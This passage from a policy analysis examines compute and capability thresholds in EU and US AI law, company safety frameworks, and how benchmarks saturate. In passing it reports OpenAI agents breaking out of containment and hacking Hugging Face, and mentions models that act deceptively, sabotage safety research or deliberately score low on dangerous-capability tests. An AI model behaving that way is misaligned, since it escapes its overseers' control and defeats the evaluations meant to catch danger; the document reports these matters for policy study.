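In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have made the rule less dependent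 on compute.

Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025), but Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have published a change since.

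Most critics agree that the number needs updating, but there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. A Commission official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach the frontier with less compute.

According to Heim and Koessler, a higher threshold makes sense if models just above the line turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in smaller companies that struggle to meet the duties. They add that the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks, which are both independent of the model. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that regulators must either handle a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold over time.

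The EU could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, and that this number would stay stable until 2028. A relative threshold fits the Act's definition, which also compares a model with the most advanced ones. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may want to keep secret. A company's duties could also change because a competitor had trained a bigger model, even though its own model was no less dangerous.

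Regulators could also measure capability directly. A study for the Commission's research service, published in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining the results of varied benchmarks into a few overall measures of ability. Regulators could then compare models without knowing how they were trained. This would be closer to Article 51's stated aim, though someone would have to run the tests and replace benchmarks as models mastered them.

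### Compute as a first filter

In Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a first filter, the filter only has to ensure that regulators know which models exist and that companies put enough effort into understanding the risks. It can do this without being a good measure of danger. If the law requires precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, a company should be able to drop them when they prove unnecessary.

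For this purpose, a number known before training has an advantage over a better one available only later. Developers also can't easily stay below the threshold by using less compute, because with a given design and training method, less compute usually produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and ability only gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

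They also consider the exact counting method unimportant, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, a 30 per cent error equals about ten weeks of growth. This is a fair point about the frontier as a whole, but it is less comforting for a company whose total is close to 10^25.

The defence is strongest if crossing the threshold mainly leads to further examination. Heim and Koessler judged that the European law largely works this way, since the measures a provider must take depend on its own risk assessment. But all the extra duties, including incident reporting and security, apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold. If the model is weak, the burden on its provider depends on how easily the provider can get it removed from the category.

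### Reasoning, distillation and hidden compute

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, sign of risk. If it is not sufficient, some models above the threshold will be harmless, which is tolerable in a first filter because closer review will identify them. The problem is more serious if it is not necessary, because some dangerous models will then fall below the threshold and will not be selected for closer review. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named three developments that make this worse: more efficient training, distillation, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its own attempts.

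Many newer models, known as reasoning models, do extra computing while they answer, which is not part of the training total. If a provider let the same model spend ten times as long on each question, it might solve much harder problems, but its legal position would not change. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate reasoning models' training compute, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold.

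Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the computation. The guidelines count the computation used to generate outputs that are not public, but not the computation used to train the teacher, which may be much greater. If the teacher is on the EU market, the Act can cover it separately. It is less clear whether the Act covers a teacher that a company uses only internally, although the guidelines treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

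Splitting training between companies raises a similar difficulty. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after the main training run counts as part of the same model, and when a developer merges several models, their compute is added together. But companies that train the model later may each stay below the one-third limit even if the combined total is above 10^25.

A company could also fail to declare a training run. Erben and colleagues discuss ways to detect this, including checking whether two methods of estimating compute agree, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers. If a provider fails to give the Commission a required notification, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's extra duties then apply from the date the model met the condition.

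In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures.

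## The American 10^26 threshold and the models that fall below it

The main American threshold is ten times as high as the European one. California and New York place special duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a figure they took from a federal order that is no longer in force. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below this figure.

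### From a federal order to state laws

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report it to the federal government, describe how they protected the model's files, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was roughly five times higher and was set for the next generation of models.

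The figure was also meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the department was then supposed to update regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any had come into force.

California legislators kept the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that a law limited to the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same compute threshold. According to its legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and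 may require another law.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, as closely tracking California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

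### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. New York also counts later training, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

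Both laws then divide developers by revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report about it at release. Only a "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has the heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

As Mondaq explains, New York's first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended definition of a frontier model uses compute alone, so about eight months before Anthropic's disclosure, New York had dropped its only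 provision for capable models that need little compute.

| Rule | Models covered | Test on companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 and $100 million | None | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
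| RAISE Act, first version | Over 10^26, and some distilled models | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Amended March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force from January 2027 |

In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on another developer's model are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies that fine-tune another company's model are harder to classify, because the model's compute total includes the original training. California's definition deals with this by requiring that the developer itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU's rule for modified models, a company can become responsible after adding compute equal to only a third of the original training.

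### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), discusses how AI companies might agree to control the pace of development and mostly concerns pretraining loss, a different measure of progress.

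Kaplan attributes recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to anything else. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, also reports that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. It would still need a great deal of compute, but much of that would go into experiments and artificial training data, which California's definition doesn't mention.

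Anthropic had corrected an outsider before, in March 2025, when it told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company expected future models to be much bigger.

Outsiders often have to work backwards from prices and hardware, and small changes in their assumptions have large effects. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's article, in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov lowered the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. Because the number of tokens is itself a multiple of the number of parameters, the usual formula becomes

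training compute ≈ 6 × tokens per parameter × parameters².

The old inputs give 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 3.0 × 10^26, and the new ones give 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25. Both are guesses about the same model, but the first is above the 10^26 threshold and the second is below it.

### What the disclosure means for coverage

According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on X that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. State law also counts these later stages, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

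Anthropic probably remains covered. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" allows for some models above it. Nesov expects these to include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models. But several duties apply only to models above the threshold. If a new Claude model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 would not require a transparency report for it, although Anthropic could still publish one. A rival that never exceeded 10^26 operations in any training run would have none of the law's duties for frontier developers, however capable its models were.

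In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 figure for already leaving one incident outside regulation, in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But compute may not have been the only reason. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or injury, so a purely digital break-in could fall outside that provision even if the model was far above 10^26.

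### How better algorithms move the threshold

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much training compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. It improves when they find better model designs, training methods or data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations today can be matched after t years with

C / g^t operations.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that g is about 6. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The first figure is below the American threshold but above the European one, and the second is below both. A developer that still used 10^26 operations in two years would get a model as good as one that would take 3.6 × 10^27 with today's methods.

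A fixed threshold therefore gets weaker as a measure of ability, even though the number of models above it may rise as computing becomes cheaper. Other estimates of efficiency suggest a slower change:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Compute after one year | After two years | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, converted to a yearly rate | 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
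| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

The middle row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study that found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The lowest estimate comes from Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, who trained models using different combinations of each year's published methods and public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If these improvements combine independently, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

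These experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more at larger scales, so the estimate is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning and the leading companies' secret methods. Estimates from benchmark scores can be too high if developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Past rates may also be a poor guide to 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's models began improving at text prediction about seven times faster that year than before.

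These rates all measure how quickly developers can match an existing ability. Kaplan's disclosure is a bigger problem for the 10^26 threshold because it concerns frontier models, which the threshold was meant to cover.

Google's 10,000-year estimate failed for a similar reason. Better classical programs needed fewer operations to get the same result. The researchers who challenged it published their programs, so anyone could see how far the estimate had fallen. AI companies keep most of their methods secret, and a regulator may therefore not learn that a compute threshold has stopped working until a company chooses to disclose that.

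Compute still matters when methods become more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods introduced in 2026 tripled efficiency. If so, a developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match a stronger model. How much a compute rule misses depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require and how many developers know the best methods.

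### Lowering the threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish says the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals. He considers it reasonable that more Claude models would come under the rules. The lower figure would match the EU's, so companies would have one threshold to watch in both places, although the two jurisdictions would still count operations slightly differently.

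David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected when a federal bill drafted by Anthropic began circulating with a 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He has grounds to expect the bill's reach to grow, since Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. But a revenue test like those in California and New York could exempt startups from the heaviest duties without raising the compute threshold.

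A bigger weakness is that the lower threshold would also soon go out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold one-tenth as high would last about 15 months before developers could again match today's 10^26 models without crossing it.

A low threshold also does not guarantee strong duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in Congress, and argued that the draft could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that lawmakers would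 naturally read a draft bill as a statement of what the company wanted.

### Updating the threshold regularly

Another fix is to review the threshold on a schedule. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This brings in new evidence and leaves the decision to elected lawmakers, but the definitions don't change unless they pass another law. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and still hasn't done so, which suggests that the power to update a threshold isn't enough.

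A formula could lower the threshold automatically, on a schedule companies would know in advance, without reopening the political argument every year. But the rate is hard to choose. To keep covering what 10^26 operations can achieve today, the threshold would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^25 after two years on the lowest estimate in the table and to 2.8 × 10^24 on the highest, a tenfold difference as large as the gap between the American and European rules.

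If the highest estimate held, the threshold would fall below 10^23 in under four years. The EU uses that figure only to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A rule permanently tied to 2026 capabilities would then cover a huge number of ordinary models, many probably harmless by then because defences had improved. Tying the threshold to the frontier would avoid this, but the rule would stop covering older models even if they were still dangerous.

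### Thresholds for companies

Regulators could also apply thresholds to companies instead of training runs. Companies already track their revenue and spending, which are harder to misjudge than the compute behind one model. Total spending also includes the experiments and data generation that Kaplan considers increasingly important. A company threshold could cover everything a leading developer makes, including small models and models it uses only internally.

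The revenue tests in California and New York apply only to companies that have already trained a model above 10^26, so they can only reduce the number of companies with the heaviest duties. Revenue is also a poor sign of danger. A well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model without any revenue, and a large company could pass the $500 million threshold through an unrelated business.

Spending on research comes closer. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would limit how the largest developers use AI and computing power in their own research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The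 spending threshold, which counts compute and staff pay, should exclude almost all startups. That answers much of Sacks's objection to the lower compute figure, but the threshold would also miss a small company that copied a dangerous ability cheaply. Companies might also dispute which salaries and computers count as frontier research.

### Decisions without a published number

The most forceful American intervention of 2026 did not use a published numerical threshold. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The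 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless describes what followed as a licensing system in practice.

This approach avoids the problem with Claude's training compute, because officials can act against a model however many operations were used to train it. They can also act quickly on evidence they can't publish. However, a developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will be next, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat a similar model from another company the same way. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. The same department had published a table of qubit counts and error rates for quantum computers, and although it explained those numbers poorly, exporters could look up their own machines in it.

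Congress is considering several bills that would give such decisions a clearer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. A block would depend on an official's finding about the particular model, whatever measure the regulator used to choose which models to examine.

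The bills differ in what else would prompt government action. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model, so a planned release would trigger review. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies more on evaluation. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so the rate of progress could also be a trigger. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time if efficiency is improving sixfold a year.

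A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits. A list of traits is closer to the concern than a count of operations, but someone has to decide whether a model has those traits. Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI systems that already exist.

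## Capability tests and company safety frameworks

Some of the largest AI developers have set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a model has them. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and many of the tests it could use stop being informative within a year or two.

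### How a framework works

The details differ between companies, but the procedure is roughly the same:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which the danger becomes serious.
2. It chooses tests that should give some warning before a model reaches that level. They include sets of expert questions, simulated break-ins to computer networks, and trials that compare people working with and without the model.
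3. Staff weigh the test results together with other evidence, and the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests or better protection of the model's files against theft.

The description in the first step is the capability threshold, and the decision in the third step is the trigger. The test scores are a proxy for the threshold, so two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

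The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the company must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". It adds lower alert thresholds so that a test can give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

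All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set it at different points. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, summarises Anthropic's current wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

| Framework | Threshold for faster AI research, in brief |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research |
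| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | AI research is fully automated, shown for example by months of progress at five times the 2024 rate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |

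If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold. It might also cross Google DeepMind's, depending on the meaning of "substantially", but it would fall well short of the example in OpenAI's Critical level. By contrast, governments that regulate quantum computers agreed on the same table.

### Safeguards without proof

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, it applied for the first time the safeguards that its framework requires for High capability in cybersecurity. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. A few months earlier, in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had described that model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected abilities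 to keep rising quickly.

OpenAI trained the new model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes a second layer, in which automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to an older, less capable model. The company expected this to affect only a very small part of its traffic. It also set up a trusted-access programme for the model's more advanced abilities.

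OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision more simply. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only the post would think OpenAI had measured the model's ability and found it above the threshold.

Other companies had made similar decisions in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists those for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In each case, the company could neither prove nor rule out that the model posed a risk by helping with biological, chemical or similar weapons.

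This reverses the burden of proof in the quantum disputes, where a team has to show that its machine did something new. The reversal makes sense because a false claim of quantum advantage embarrasses a laboratory, while a missed weapons risk could kill people. A false alarm also does harm, since a security researcher doing legitimate work may end up with a weaker model, but that harm is usually easier to undo.

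A precautionary decision also depends on how demanding the tests are. A company can rule out an ability if its model clearly fails a demanding test. If the test is too easy, the company can no longer rule the ability out once models start to pass, even if they are still far from dangerous. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach different decisions because one had a harder test.

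### The duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to write, publish and comply with these frameworks, which were previously voluntary. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

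The law had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself rather than the filters against hackers. OpenAI's framework calls for these safeguards in case the model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release.

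OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. In OpenAI's interpretation, the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

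OpenAI's reading may well be what the framework's drafters intended. But the clarification came out with the model it exempted, so nobody outside the company could have relied on it beforehand. Defenders of Google's 2019 quantum claim also adjusted the definition of the task afterwards, but a company bound by a published promise stands to gain from the interpretation it chooses.

The dispute also suggests two ways the law could backfire, though both are inferences from a single case. A cautious legal department might prefer vague promises because precise ones are easier to break. Companies may also become slower to declare precautionary ratings. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by declaring a High rating that it could not prove, and if every such rating brings a full set of enforceable duties, the next company may wait for stronger evidence.

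### How tests wear out

A test can only distinguish between models that each pass part of it and fail the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that bad and terrible models both score 0 per cent, while good and excellent models both score 100. Models now improve so quickly that their scores don't stay between the two for long.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is one example. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models.

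Developers have had the same difficulty with tests that, unlike FrontierMath, are meant to detect dangerous abilities. According to a thread wunan shared on LessWrong, an Anthropic system card described all the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. A saturated test can't help a company rule out an ability. It also can't establish that the ability is there, because the test may be much easier than the real work. The company then has to look for other evidence.

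SWE-bench Verified failed for different reasons. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes tests written by programmers. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark in 2024, said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

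These faults push the score in opposite directions, because a model gains credit for published fixes it remembers and loses credit for correct fixes that a bad test rejects. The total could look plausible even if many individual problems are scored wrongly. Memorised answers also resemble the classical programs that got good cross-entropy scores without simulating the quantum circuit, since in both cases a good score is possible without the ability being tested.

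### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company that helps pay for a test can gain an advantage on it, or at least appear to. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored above about 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, a contractor writing on LessWrong as Meemi complained that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known about the funding.

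Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI agreed that the organisation should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder. *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The two organisations had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train on the material.

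No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken this agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which kinds of problem to practise or by choosing the model version that scores best. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10 per cent. The gap had innocent explanations. OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer than Epoch did, the set of problems had changed, and the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December.

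The affair shows the value of a held-out set of problems that the developer has never seen. If a model does as well on these as on the rest, the developer's access probably made little difference. Without a held-out set, outsiders have to trust the developer's promise. But a held-out set would not reveal a deliberately low score, which a developer or a model may have reason to produce in a test of dangerous abilities.

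### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, uses a measure that does not have a fixed maximum. It gives the same tasks to people and to AI models, and rates each task by how long people need for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In its basic form, the calculation fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

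Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

The scale has no upper limit, but METR can only measure a long horizon if it has enough long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described METR's task set as nearly saturated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a human instead of measuring it.

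A small number of tasks can also make the result easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the earlier task set, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time. Solving one or two more would have raised the horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were hacking exercises or machine-learning projects, which developers were already training their models to do for other reasons.

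On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger set of results, which added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title states that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year. In January, Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for task length at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

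If the trend continues, METR will need tasks that take people about ten working weeks by late 2027. Paying several experts to attempt each one would be very expensive, and newer models would be available by the time they finished.

Length is only part of the problem, because the models did much less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is good.

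Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave models its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capabilities ranking, met the standard expected of an employee.

A model's weak judgement is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. It could prevent the model from running a research programme, but it matters less in hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked and the model can keep trying.

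### A steady trend and an uncertain level

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. This matters for anyone setting a threshold in hours, because it made progress from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

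ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human completion times. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

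Suppose a rule applied to any model with a horizon above 40 hours. If measurements could be off by a factor of 2.3, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rule might take effect about four months too early or too late. That error is tolerable for a warning, but a company near the threshold could dispute the measurement. The range Cotra gave for Opus 4.6 is even wider, covering about 13 months of progress at the same rate.

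### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

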